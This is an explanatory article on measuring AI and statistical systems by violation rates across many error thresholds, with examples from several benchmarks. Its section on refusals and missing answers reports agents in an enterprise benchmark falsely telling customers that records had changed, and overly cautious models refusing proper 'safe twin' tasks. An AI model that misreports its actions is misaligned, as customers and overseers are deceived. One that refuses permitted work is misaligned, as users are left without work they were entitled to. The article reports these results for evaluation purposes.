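# Reporting violation rates across a range of error thresholds when the intended use is not yet known

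## What a violation rate is and why one threshold is not enough

A violation rate is the share of a system's outputs whose error exceeds a stated limit. For example, a weather service might report the share of days on which its temperature forecast was off by more than two degrees. The rate depends on the limit as well as the system, so raising the limit lowers the rate even though the forecasts are no more accurate.

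Evaluators often have to measure a system before anyone has set the error limit. They can pick a conventional limit and report one rate, or report the rate at every limit from very strict to very lenient, which gives a curve. The curve takes almost no extra work because every point on it comes from the same measured errors.

### Definitions and a worked example

The error size, E, is a non-negative number expressing how far one output is from what it should be, or how badly it breaks a rule. The error threshold, τ, is the largest error size that still counts as acceptable; "tolerance" means the same thing. A case whose error size is greater than the threshold is a violation. The violation rate at threshold τ is

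V(τ) = P(E > τ),

the probability that a case is a violation. With n measured cases, the evaluator estimates it by counting the violations and dividing by n.

Suppose a courier company's software predicts delivery times, and its predictions for ten deliveries missed by 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40 minutes. At a threshold of 2 minutes, six of them are violations (3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40), so V(2) = 0.6. The prediction that missed by exactly 2 minutes is not a violation, because the error has to exceed the threshold. At 5 minutes there are four violations, and at 10 minutes there are two.

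Now suppose a competing product missed on the same deliveries by 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 minutes.

| Threshold | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 5 minutes | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| 10 minutes | 2/10 | 0/10 |

An evaluator who reported only the five-minute threshold would call the two products equal. A restaurant that needs predictions good to two minutes cannot use the second product. A warehouse that books its loading dock in ten-minute slots would do well with the second product but would find the first wrong on one delivery in five.

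A threshold sweep computes the violation rate at many thresholds from one set of errors, and the violation-rate curve plots V(τ) against τ. The curve is V(τ) = 1 − F(τ), where F(τ) = P(E ≤ τ) is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the share of cases with errors at or below τ. The curve never rises as τ grows, since any error greater than 10 minutes is also greater than 5. Equivalently, as Feng proves in *JevBench* (2026), a test that passes at one tolerance passes at every larger one. For a finite sample, the curve falls in steps. The first product's curve starts at 0.9, because one prediction was exact, drops by 0.1 for each remaining case when τ reaches its error, and reaches zero at 40 minutes. A sorted list of the ten errors therefore contains the same information as the curve.

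### Why the deployment threshold may be unknown

The deployment threshold is the error threshold that a particular application requires. A firm buying software for one job can often state this threshold, but the developer of a general-purpose system usually cannot, because the system will have many users with different needs.

*Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (Picheny, 2026), for example, reports how well Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed YouTube videos in seven languages. The usual measure of error is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. It averaged about 30%, and further training on similar recordings reduced it to 21.7%. Whether that is low enough depends on how the transcripts will be used. Picheny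 wanted them for tools that pick out cultural cues in conversation, but had neither open-source software nor controlled data of that kind to test them on.

As a stand-in, Picheny used results from Shapira, Chazan and Cohen's *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025). They gave language models increasingly faulty transcripts to use in three different tasks. Their "noise-toleration point" is the lowest word error rate at which the score on a task becomes significantly worse than with a perfect transcript. Across four models, it ranged from 7% to 30% for summarising, from 5% to 34% for answering questions, and from 44% to 71% for dialogue act classification (labelling each utterance as a question, a request and so on). A transcript with a 40% word error rate is therefore still usable for labelling with every model they tested, but too poor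 for summarising with any of them.

Picheny suggests that a rate of 20% would give results close to those from perfect transcripts, but calls the argument highly speculative. The ranges support it only for the more robust models, since the least robust began to fail at 5% or 7%. The noise-toleration point is also a rough proxy for what a user would accept. It depends partly on how precisely the experimenters measured the score, because a noisier score has to fall further before the drop is statistically significant.

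Users who read the transcripts themselves may disagree too. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026), in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, wanted to count how many corrections a transcript needs before a person would find it acceptable. To do this, they needed a cutoff on a measure of the distance in meaning between the transcript and the reference. They write that they know of no evidence for a universal cutoff, as it may vary with the context and the reader. They did not search for one themselves.

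The experiment by Bañeras-Roux and colleagues shows how much the choice of cutoff matters. They used a French dataset in which at least five people had picked the better of two faulty transcripts, and checked how often the word-level correction count agreed with the human choice. When the people were unanimous, the count matched them 63.6% of the time with a cutoff of 0.004, 67.9% with 0.024 and 30.9% with 0.4. They kept the cutoff that agreed best with the human choices. This is a reasonable way to find a good cutoff for the average reader, but it is of little use for readers with different needs.

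In other cases, a measurement exists before anyone has agreed how to use it. *A novel graphical evaluation of agreement* (2022) discusses 219 features that software computes from CT scans of lung tumours, in the hope that some will help predict patient outcomes. A difference between two readings of such a feature has no clear clinical meaning, so nobody can set an acceptable difference in advance. The paper's remedy is the concordance correlation coefficient, which needs no threshold because it compares the disagreement between readings with the spread among patients.

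Two instruments can score high on the index and still disagree too much for a particular use, as another example in the same paper shows. Two meters for measuring how fast a person can breathe out scored 0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the smaller meter was unfit for clinical use, because the range containing 95% of its differences from the larger one extended about 82 litres per minute in either direction. A user with a definite need still has to see the errors in their original units.

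### What one threshold hides

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events. Both are historical models, and their scores are no guide to current systems, but the way the paper reported those scores is useful here.

Since nobody knew the right answers, Fluri and colleagues looked for forecasts that contradicted one another. In the negation check, a model gave the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, and the error size was the distance between their sum and 1. In the paraphrasing check, the error size was the largest gap between forecasts for differently worded versions of one question. In the monotonicity check, the model forecast a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as a sprint record, for five different years. The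 Bayes' rule check compared forecasts for two events with forecasts for each event given the other. Every error size lies between 0 and 1. The main results are the mean error size and the share of "strong" violations, those above 0.2.

| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo, above 0.2 | GPT-4, above 0.2 | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean | GPT-4, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
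| Paraphrasing | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For a user whose error threshold is 0.2, GPT-4 did much better on negation but only a little better on Bayes' rule, where the gap is five question sets out of 51.

A user may instead need the two negation forecasts to match within 0.05. GPT-4's violation rate at that threshold must be at least 10.9%, because the rate never rises as the threshold increases. It could be as high as 100%, since a mean of 0.10 is compatible with every pair missing by more than 0.05. A user who can accept errors of up to 0.4 is hardly better off. At that threshold, GPT-4's rate is between zero and 10.9% and GPT-3.5-turbo's is between about 6% and 52.6%, so we cannot tell from the two published figures for each model which was more consistent.

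Histograms in the paper's appendix show that GPT-3.5-turbo had a heavy tail of very large negation errors that GPT-4 lacked. Fluri and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-3.5-turbo had often missed the word "not", or had reasoned correctly and then given the probability of the original event. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to both an event and its negation has an error of 0.8. This fault is different from slight inconsistency and probably needs a different fix, but at a cutoff of 0.2, an error of 0.8 and an error of 0.21 each count as one violation.

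Reporting the mean error as well does not make up for the missing thresholds. The appendix also has results at a higher "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random. In those results, GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule by violation rate, exceeding 0.2 in 74.5% of question sets against 64.7%, yet its mean error was slightly lower, at 0.23 against 0.24. A threshold of 0.2 is also stricter in some rows of the table than in others. The Bayes' rule measure involves a square root, so an error of 0.2 there corresponds to a raw discrepancy of only 0.04. Fluri and colleagues reported their tests of chess engines at six thresholds, and they could have used several here too.

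However, one threshold is sometimes enough. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) covers 96 trials in which AI agents carried out steps of a research analysis. Doubling the tolerance left 92% of the pass/fail verdicts unchanged, and halving it left 88% unchanged, so most trials were not close to the threshold. But on one task, computing features from the data, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, failed all three trials at half the tolerance and passed all three at double. The evaluators could tell that their threshold mattered little overall but a great deal on that task only because they had tried others.

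### Error thresholds and decision cutoffs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve also involves varying a threshold, but it serves a different purpose. Many systems turn an internal score into a decision with a cutoff. For example, a fraud detector might flag every payment that scores above 0.7. Lowering the cutoff catches more fraud but also flags more honest payments. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, and each point comes from a different setting of the classifier's own threshold (Bi and Bennett, *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, 2003).

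Changing an error threshold does not change a system's outputs, only which errors a user will accept, whereas changing a decision cutoff changes what the system does. The operator can choose the cutoff, but the deployment threshold depends on the application. Bi and Bennett describe their curve of accuracy against tolerance as a trade-off between the two. That term is likely to mislead, because tolerating larger errors does not make a system more accurate.

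The two sweeps are easiest to confuse when a system may decline to answer. Suppose the first courier product withholds predictions when its confidence is low, and this removes the two deliveries it got wrong by 15 and 40 minutes. V(10) drops from 2/10 to 0/8, although customers' tolerance for error hasn't changed. The whole curve shifts because the system now answers an easier set of cases. An evaluator should therefore hold the abstention cutoff fixed during a threshold sweep and report both the cutoff and the share of cases left unanswered. Each cutoff of interest needs its own curve.

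### Where the method comes from

Bi and Bennett worked on regression, the prediction of numerical quantities. They started from a method of fitting models that ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. Because the modeller has no way of knowing beforehand which tolerance to choose, they plotted the share of predictions within tolerance at every tolerance. This plot is called the regression error characteristic curve, and they showed that the area above it estimates the average error. Subtracting the curve from one gives the violation rate at each tolerance.

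Medical researchers developed much the same plot to compare two observers' measurements of the same patient. *Assessment of agreement of a quantitative variable* (Luiz, Costa and Kale, 2003) uses a survival curve, which normally shows the share of patients still alive after a given time, replacing time with the size of the disagreement.

Sánchez González, Martínez and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing practical skills in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, used this "survival-agreement plot" to compare three instructors with a sensor-equipped manikin. The instructors and the manikin each gave 54 trainees a score out of 100 for their chest compressions. At a threshold of 10 points, an instructor and the manikin disagreed on about 70% of trainees, and they reached 90% agreement only at a threshold above 40 points. A reader can find the disagreement rate at either threshold, or any in between, from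 the plot. Unlike V(τ), the plot counts a difference exactly equal to the threshold as a disagreement.

Measurement statisticians call a single point on such a curve the coverage probability, which *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* credits to Lin and colleagues. It is the probability that two devices differ by less than a boundary κ fixed in advance, written P(|D| < κ) in *The Total Deviation Index estimated by Tolerance Intervals*. For the total deviation index, the analyst instead fixes a share of cases and finds how large the boundary must be to contain it. For the first courier product, the boundary that contains 80% of the errors is 9 minutes.

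Analysts often calculate both quantities by assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. If they do, and are centred on zero, the average squared difference determines the whole curve, so plotting it adds no information. The plot is useful when the errors don't fit this pattern. In *Automated quantification of steatosis*, Homeyer, Nasr and colleagues (2017) plotted the curve directly from the observed errors of four programs that estimate the amount of fat in liver tissue from microscope images. They did this because no general definition of the largest acceptable error existed for this measurement.

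In machine learning, the idea arrived through adversarial robustness, the study of small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a classifier to get it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting, for each allowed size of change, the share of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong, so that the analysis would not depend on one chosen size. The threshold here applies to the change in the input, not the error in the output, so the curve rises from left to right and the most demanding requirements are at the right-hand end.

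A follow-up paper, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020), examined how many thresholds were used in 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single threshold, five at two or more, and five over an extensive range. Of those last five, three analysed randomised smoothing, a defence that already produces a guaranteed safe distance for each input, and a fourth derived a theoretical bound. The fifth was the only one of the 22 to run a complete empirical sweep without relying on either. The count is too old and too narrow to describe present practice. Risse and colleagues attributed the use of so few thresholds to a lack of awareness. They also noted that a few thresholds had become standard for each dataset, though they knew of no one who had given reasons for them.

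## Measuring errors so that any threshold can be applied later

Evaluators need to record the size of the error in every case to report violation rates at several thresholds, because the number of cases that pass at one threshold does not determine the number that pass at another. Feng points out that the JevBench software stores the size of every violation, so users can rescore a finished run at any tolerance without querying the model again.

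Pass/fail marking at a strict threshold can also lower one system's score far more than another's. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on wireless-network problems, compares scoring that allows a tolerance with near-exact scoring, which requires a number to be within 0.1% of the right one. Near-exact scoring cut the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from 68.00% to 51.82%, because many of its numbers were close but not exact. A reference system that checks its answers with tools fell only from 84.64% to 79.05%. *WirelessBench* leaves a sweep of thresholds from 0.1% to 20% to future work. With the size of each error recorded, that sweep would need no new answers from the systems.

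### Absolute, relative and mixed errors

The absolute error is the distance |ŷ − y| between an answer ŷ and the correct value y, in the original units. The relative error is that distance divided by |y|, which puts large and small quantities on one scale. Tests of how well AI models read numbers off charts mostly use relative error, and *ChartAgent* (2025) describes a 5% tolerance as the standard protocol in that field.

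Relative error breaks down near zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) writes the 5% rule as

|y − ŷ| / max(|y|, 10⁻⁸) ≤ 0.05.

The 10⁻⁸ prevents a division by zero, but it does not make the result sensible. If the correct value is 0, an answer of 0.001 has an error size of 100,000.

It also works poorly for quantities whose zero is arbitrary, such as dates. A margin of 5% around the year 2008 is about 100 years in each direction. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires an exact match for years. For a sweep, recording the error in years would be better, since some users can accept an error of one year.

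Some evaluators combine absolute and relative error. One study in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which tests language models on ambiguous financial questions, uses a tolerance of 5% of the correct value or 0.5 points, whichever is larger. An evaluator can express this rule as a threshold of 0.05 on a single error size, |ŷ − y| / max(|y|, 10). Lowering the threshold to 0.02 tightens both parts of the rule, to 2% or 0.2 points. A user who wants to change only one part needs the absolute error and the correct value.

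A system can answer the wrong question and still have a small numerical error. For one investment fund in that study, the wrong plan's figure was 0.75 points from the correct one, and the tolerance was 0.74. A slightly higher tolerance would have accepted the wrong plan's figure, so the evaluators used the label in the answer, rather than the size of the error, to judge whether the system had chosen the right plan.

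The acceptable margin can also differ from question to question. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of factual questions, gives a range of acceptable answers for each numerical question. Dividing each error by its question's margin makes a threshold of 1 equivalent to the benchmark's rule, and a threshold of 2 doubles every margin.

### One-sided errors and the three measures in JevBench

A delivery ten minutes late and one ten minutes early have the same absolute error, but a customer may mind only the late one. If the evaluator records the signed error e, with positive values for late deliveries, users can later choose between the two-sided error |e| and the one-sided error max(0, e).

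JevBench uses both kinds. Feng designed it for models that read a text and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, or a list of teams that could handle a complaint. Each test measures how far a model's answers to related questions about the same text depart from a law of probability or choice, so the tests need no correct answers. Applying 50 laws to 240 invented texts gives 12,000 tests, and Feng fixed every request in advance so that every model receives the same ones.

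The error measure depends on the form of the law. Feng illustrates the three forms with a customer-support case:

- **Two sets of probabilities should match.** A model gives the billing, engineering and retention teams probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. When the same options appear in reverse order under neutral labels, it gives them 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences: ½(0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.08. It equals the largest difference in probability for any option or group of options.
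- **An equation should hold.** The model gives a probability of 0.80 that the customer asks for a refund and 0.25 that the customer does not. The two should add up to 1. The measure is the absolute gap, |0.80 + 0.25 − 1| = 0.05.
- **One probability should not exceed another.** The model gives 0.60 for a failing feature, 0.70 for a change of configuration, and 0.66 for both together. Two events cannot be more likely together than the less likely one is alone. The measure is the one-sided excess, max(0, 0.66 − 0.60) = 0.06. Had the model given 0.30 for both together, the error would have been zero, because the law sets only an upper limit.

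| Test | Error size | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.06 | Threshold 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered options | 0.08 | violation | violation | pass |
| Refund and its negation | 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Two events together | 0.06 | violation | pass | pass |

Feng uses a threshold of 0.05 throughout, so only the refund test passes, with an error of exactly 0.05. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.80 + 0.25 − 1 comes out slightly above 0.05, so a program that doesn't round the result would wrongly mark this test as failed. Evaluators should therefore round error sizes before comparing them with a threshold.

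A low error on these tests means only that a model's answers agree with one another. Feng also scored a dummy model that gives every option the same probability whatever the text. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models, but its accuracy was 39.8%, no better than guessing. Before settling on an error measure, it helps to check what a useless system would score.

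### Why a common unit does not make errors equally serious

All three measures are in units of probability, so Feng can apply one threshold to all 50 laws. But an error of 0.05 means different things under different laws. Under the law that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, the error cannot exceed 1. Under inclusion–exclusion, which requires the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" to have the same total as those of A and B, it can reach 2. Inclusion–exclusion also involves four answers, while the negation law involves two, so if every answer is off by up to 0.02, the error can reach 0.08 under inclusion–exclusion but only 0.04 under the negation law.

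Some laws are also hard to break. When a model gives three statements a probability of 0.6 each, the lower limit on the probability that all three are true is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, so any answer satisfies it. Feng found that this limit was zero or less in 84% of the tests of that law. Pooling such tests with harder ones lowers the whole violation-rate curve regardless of how well the model follows the laws, so evaluators should plot a curve for each law before combining them.

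Even under one law, gaps of equal size can differ in importance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) criticises the mostly linear measures of Fluri and colleagues for ignoring this. For example, one forecaster might give 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, while another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair should sum to 1 and is off by 0.10. But the first forecaster's answers imply a 50% and a 40% chance of the event, while the second's imply an 11% and a 1% chance that it does not happen, an elevenfold difference.

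Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecasts as betting prices and measure the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For forecasts p of an event and q of its negation, this is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The formula gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Profit is a common unit for all ten consistency rules, and it suits people who bet on forecasts. But someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 45% would find the first pair worse, because its two answers lead to opposite decisions.

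If one measure is an increasing function of another, switching between them rescales the threshold axis but keeps the cases in the same order. The profit measure changes the order, so readers can't work out its curve from a list of absolute gaps. Evaluators should therefore keep the raw outputs as well as the error sizes.

### Several versions of one case

Evaluators often test a case in several versions, such as five wordings of the same question. Suppose the errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.09, and the threshold is 0.05. The case is a violation if the evaluator uses the worst error, 0.09, but passes if they use the average, 0.03. An evaluator who tried one wording at random would have a one in five chance of finding a violation.

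For some laws in JevBench, a single request covers all the versions of a case, and the error size is the largest among them. Other laws need a separate request for each version, and for these Feng tests one version per case, rotating through the versions from case to case. The violation rate for these laws estimates the share of case-and-version pairs that break the law, which is never higher than the share of cases with at least one failing version and may be much lower.

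The average error across versions is appropriate for a user who will see all of them and can tolerate an occasional bad answer. If one bad answer is enough to cause harm, the worst error is more appropriate. It tends to grow with the number of versions tried, so a report that uses it has to state that number.

### Refusals and missing answers

A refusal or a malformed answer has no error size. Leaving such cases out can make a system look more accurate than it is, as happened with the courier product that withheld its least confident predictions. Feng limits this effect by scoring a law only if at least 95% of its planned tests produced a usable answer. One model, NeoHorse-Jev-4B, got no overall score because its server rejected long lists of questions and returned nothing for one of the laws.

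In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) leave unanswered cases out of the violation rate but report how many there were. They gave 19 models 41 office tasks in a simulated company, three times each. A typical violation was telling a customer that a record had changed after the system had refused the change. Of the 2,304 runs with an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. Another 33 had no answer. They acknowledge that leaving these out favours a model that refuses to start a hard task.

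A reader can use the counts to bound the effect of missing answers. Claude Fable 5.1 committed violations in 45 of 117 answered runs, or 38%, and left six unanswered. Its rate over all 123 runs would be 37% if none of the missing six were violations and 41% if all of them were. The same method gives bounds for a whole curve. Assigning each missing answer an error size of zero produces the lowest possible curve, and assigning it an infinite error size produces the highest. With m answers missing out of n, the two curves differ by m/n at every threshold.

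Sadon and colleagues included "safe twins", tasks that look like the risky ones but in which the requested action is proper, and counted refusing them as a violation. Some models still benefited from caution. Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, at 23%, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. In another 64, it neither committed a violation nor did the task.

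A system can also hedge by giving several answers. If an evaluator measured the error from the closest guess, a long list of guesses would have a very small error. Under the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified*, such a list counts as "not attempted".

### When the threshold changes what happens next

In all of these examples, the threshold only sorts existing results. In some applications it also affects what happens next, because a dissatisfied user stops using the system.

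*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that build a web application over ten successive requests. The benchmark has 32 applications, for a total of 320 requests. After each request, a second agent tries out the application in a browser. From the second request on, it runs five tests: three of the new feature, one of how that feature works with an earlier one, and one of something the user had requested before. Each test is scored 0, ½ or 1, and the accuracy of request r, a_r, is the average of its test scores.

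The tolerance t in EvoWeb is the lowest accuracy that the user will accept, so the strict end is at t = 1. (With an error size of 1 − a_r, the error threshold is 1 − t.) The user continues only while every request so far has scored at least t. Let g_r(t) be 1 if the user gets as far as request r and 0 otherwise:

g_r(t) = 1 if a_j ≥ t for every earlier request j, and g_1(t) = 1.

With R requests in total, Nukrai and colleagues define two curves:

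Q(t) = (1/R) Σ g_r(t) a_r

S(t) = Σ g_r(t) · 1[a_r ≥ t]

The term 1[a_r ≥ t] equals 1 if request r is satisfactory and 0 otherwise. Q(t), the "delivered functionality", is the average accuracy when requests the user never reaches count as zero. S(t), the "request survival", is the number of satisfactory requests in a row from the start.

Suppose that an agent scores 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 on five requests.

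| Tolerance t | Requests reached | Q(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |

The score on the request that makes the user leave still counts toward Q but not S. Unlike an ordinary violation rate, both curves depend on the order of the cases. If an agent scores 0.5 on the first of ten requests and 1 on the rest, a user with a tolerance of 0.6 leaves after the first request and Q(0.6) is 0.05. If the 0.5 comes last, Q(0.6) is 0.95. The evaluator therefore has to store the scores in order, and a marking error on an early request distorts the curves more than one on a late request.

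Nukrai and colleagues ran all ten requests regardless of the scores, and worked out afterwards where each user would have stopped. The stopping rule makes a large difference to Q. For Anthropic's Fable 5, Q is 0.897 for a user who never leaves and 0.208 for one who leaves after the first imperfect result.

This replay is valid because the agent gets no test results between requests, so it does the same work whatever the user's tolerance. The results of the first three requests in the full run are exactly what a user who leaves after three would have seen. Some earlier benchmarks, such as Web-Bench, end a run at the first failed check, so they can't be used to determine what a more patient user would have received.

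Replay is not valid if the threshold affects what the agent works with. If a user reports a fault and asks for a repair, the application is different from then on, a situation that Nukrai and colleagues leave to future work. The same problem arises if the agent sees its scores or tries again until it passes. In any of these cases, an evaluator has to run the agent separately at each threshold.

The replay also assumes that a disappointed user never comes back, but some faults in EvoWeb went away without any complaint. Of the tests that had failed, 21% passed in full when the browser agent repeated them after a later request, although some of those changes may reflect inconsistent marking. A user who put up with such a fault would eventually have had a working feature.

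### Searching for the smallest change that causes an error

An adversarial attack of a fixed size gives a yes or a no for each input: either the attacker found a change of that size that makes the classifier wrong, or not. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change found for input x, the classifier's robust accuracy at size ε is

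ρ(ε) = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

So one number per input is enough for the whole curve. The attacker's success rate is 1 − ρ(ε). Inputs the classifier gets wrong without interference have d(x) = 0, so ρ(0) is its ordinary accuracy. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, works at one size at a time. To draw its curve for comparison, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten sizes for each model and join the points with straight lines.

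The evaluator still has to decide how to measure the size of a change. For an image, the size could be the largest change to any pixel value or the number of pixel values that change. A classifier that withstands slight changes across the whole image may fail when a few values change a lot, so each measure needs its own curve.

The search can miss the smallest change that fools the classifier, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the smallest such changes to four images have sizes 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the search finds changes of sizes 2, 2, 5 and 6. At ε = 4, the true robust accuracy is one in four, but the measured accuracy is two in four. The measured curve can lie above the true curve for those images but never below it, because every change the search finds does fool the classifier.

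Running several attacks and keeping the smallest change for each input lowers the curve, because different attacks do well on different inputs. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With the largest computing budget, the combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best result from the researchers' own pool of attacks on 10 to 13 of those models, depending on how the size of a change was measured. An attack better than those in the pool could still lower the curve.

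The same bias affects any worst-case error that an evaluator finds by searching. Trying a sixth wording of a question can raise the worst error found but cannot lower it.

### Thresholds that exist only in words

When people or AI models review written work, the threshold is often an instruction about what to count as an error rather than a number that can be varied. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much this instruction matters. They ran 142 recorded or scripted medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, products that draft the doctor's notes, which produced 565 notes. AI models then proposed possible errors in the notes and kept the 5,898 that they rated important enough to review.

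Fox and colleagues had one model, Claude Opus 5, review all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, or if in doubt. The lenient instruction was to confirm a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note went on record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
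|---|---|---|
| Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

"Strict" and "lenient" here describe how candidate errors are judged, not how the scribes are judged. Under the strict instruction, fewer faults in the notes count as errors, so it corresponds to the lenient end of a threshold sweep.

Switching from the strict instructions to the lenient ones turned 902 rejections into confirmations and no confirmations into rejections. In this respect the instructions behaved like numerical thresholds, because loosening a numerical threshold can never turn a confirmation into a rejection. Another pair of instructions might not show this pattern.

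However, the two instructions differ in both how serious an error has to be and how sure the reviewer has to be, so they are not simply two points on one scale. The share of candidates confirmed also changed much more for some kinds of error than for others. For text under the wrong heading, it rose from 4.3% under the study's full strict panel, which added a second model and a tiebreak, to 88.5% under the lenient instruction. The threshold also depends on which model applies the instruction. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone confirmed 17.8% of the candidates and flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

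Fox and colleagues say that neither rate is the true one. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine failures.

An evaluator who wants to vary such a threshold could ask the reviewer to grade the severity of every candidate error and to state separately how certain it is that the error is real. The grading has to come before any filtering. Fox and colleagues graded severity on a three-level scale, but only for the 618 candidates that the panel confirmed in the full study. Of the 617 with a grade, 476 were in the top level, 140 in the middle and one in the lowest. The filter and the panel had already removed most of the minor errors, so these grades cannot show how many notes would fail a user who wants minor errors corrected too.

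## Choosing the range and spacing of the thresholds

An evaluator who has recorded every error size can compute the violation rate at any threshold, but still has to choose the smallest and largest thresholds to report. At very small thresholds, measurement noise causes violations even when the system has made no mistake, and at very large ones even a useless system passes.

### Where measurement noise comes from

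The smallest threshold should not be below the noise floor, the error size below which differences reflect measurement noise rather than the system's mistakes. Rounding is the simplest kind of noise. If drivers log deliveries to the nearest minute, each recorded error can be off by half a minute, so a ten-second threshold is meaningless. Systems also round their answers. Fluri and colleagues noticed that probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were often multiples of 5%. A model that rounds 52% and 53% this way will answer 50% and 55%, which turns a difference of 0.01 into an error of 0.05.

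Some calculations also magnify small differences in their inputs. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, tested 14 language models on mechanics problems. They accepted a problem only if two independent solution methods agreed on every answer to one part in a million, but they graded the models less strictly. Their tolerance is normally 1%, and it is wider for answers that are sensitive to the given values. If changing one of those values by 0.1% moves the answer by 3%, the tolerance is 3%.

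When people supply the reference labels, their disagreements add noise. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to find the first false step in worked solutions to physics problems. In a pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators named the same step 43.4% of the time and were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time. A model that misses the reference label by one step may therefore be no worse than a second annotator.

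Reference answers can also be plainly wrong. Yeadon and colleagues took their problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions, and found the supplied answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of the 99 they checked closely. Raising the strictest threshold does not solve this, because a wrong reference answer can be far from the right one. The evaluator has to correct such answers or drop the questions.

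Language models also add noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word, does not fully prevent this. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives three reasons: processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding; the provider may send each request to different hardware; and one changed word early in a long answer can alter everything after it.

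An AI grader has the same weakness. In one evaluation in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a grader scored answers for relevance twice with identical source text, and the results were 0.4923 and 0.4111.

### Measuring the noise floor with repeated inputs

An evaluator can measure much of this noise directly:

1. Run a sample of cases several times with identical inputs, settings and grading.
2. Calculate an error size from the repeats in the same way as in the main test. If the main test uses the largest gap among four answers, use the largest gap among four repeats.
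3. Plot the share of cases whose repeats differ by more than each threshold, next to the system's own violation-rate curve.
4. Start the sweep where the repeat curve has fallen to a level that the evaluator is willing to ignore, such as 5%.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model's forecasts change with the wording of the question, and gets these results:

| Threshold | Same wording four times | Four different wordings |
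|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 43% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 27% |

The sweep should start at about 0.10. At 0.02, most questions would count as violations even if the wording made no difference.

Fluri and colleagues ran this check on GPT-3.5-turbo. In their paraphrasing test, about 30% of questions had an error above 0.2. When they asked each question four times word for word, 6% did. They concluded that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. This supports their threshold of 0.2. However, each of their forecasts was the median of several answers, so the floor is probably higher for someone who asks only once. The 6% is also only a guide to how many violations are due to chance, since the questions with unstable answers may not be the ones on which the paraphrases disagreed.

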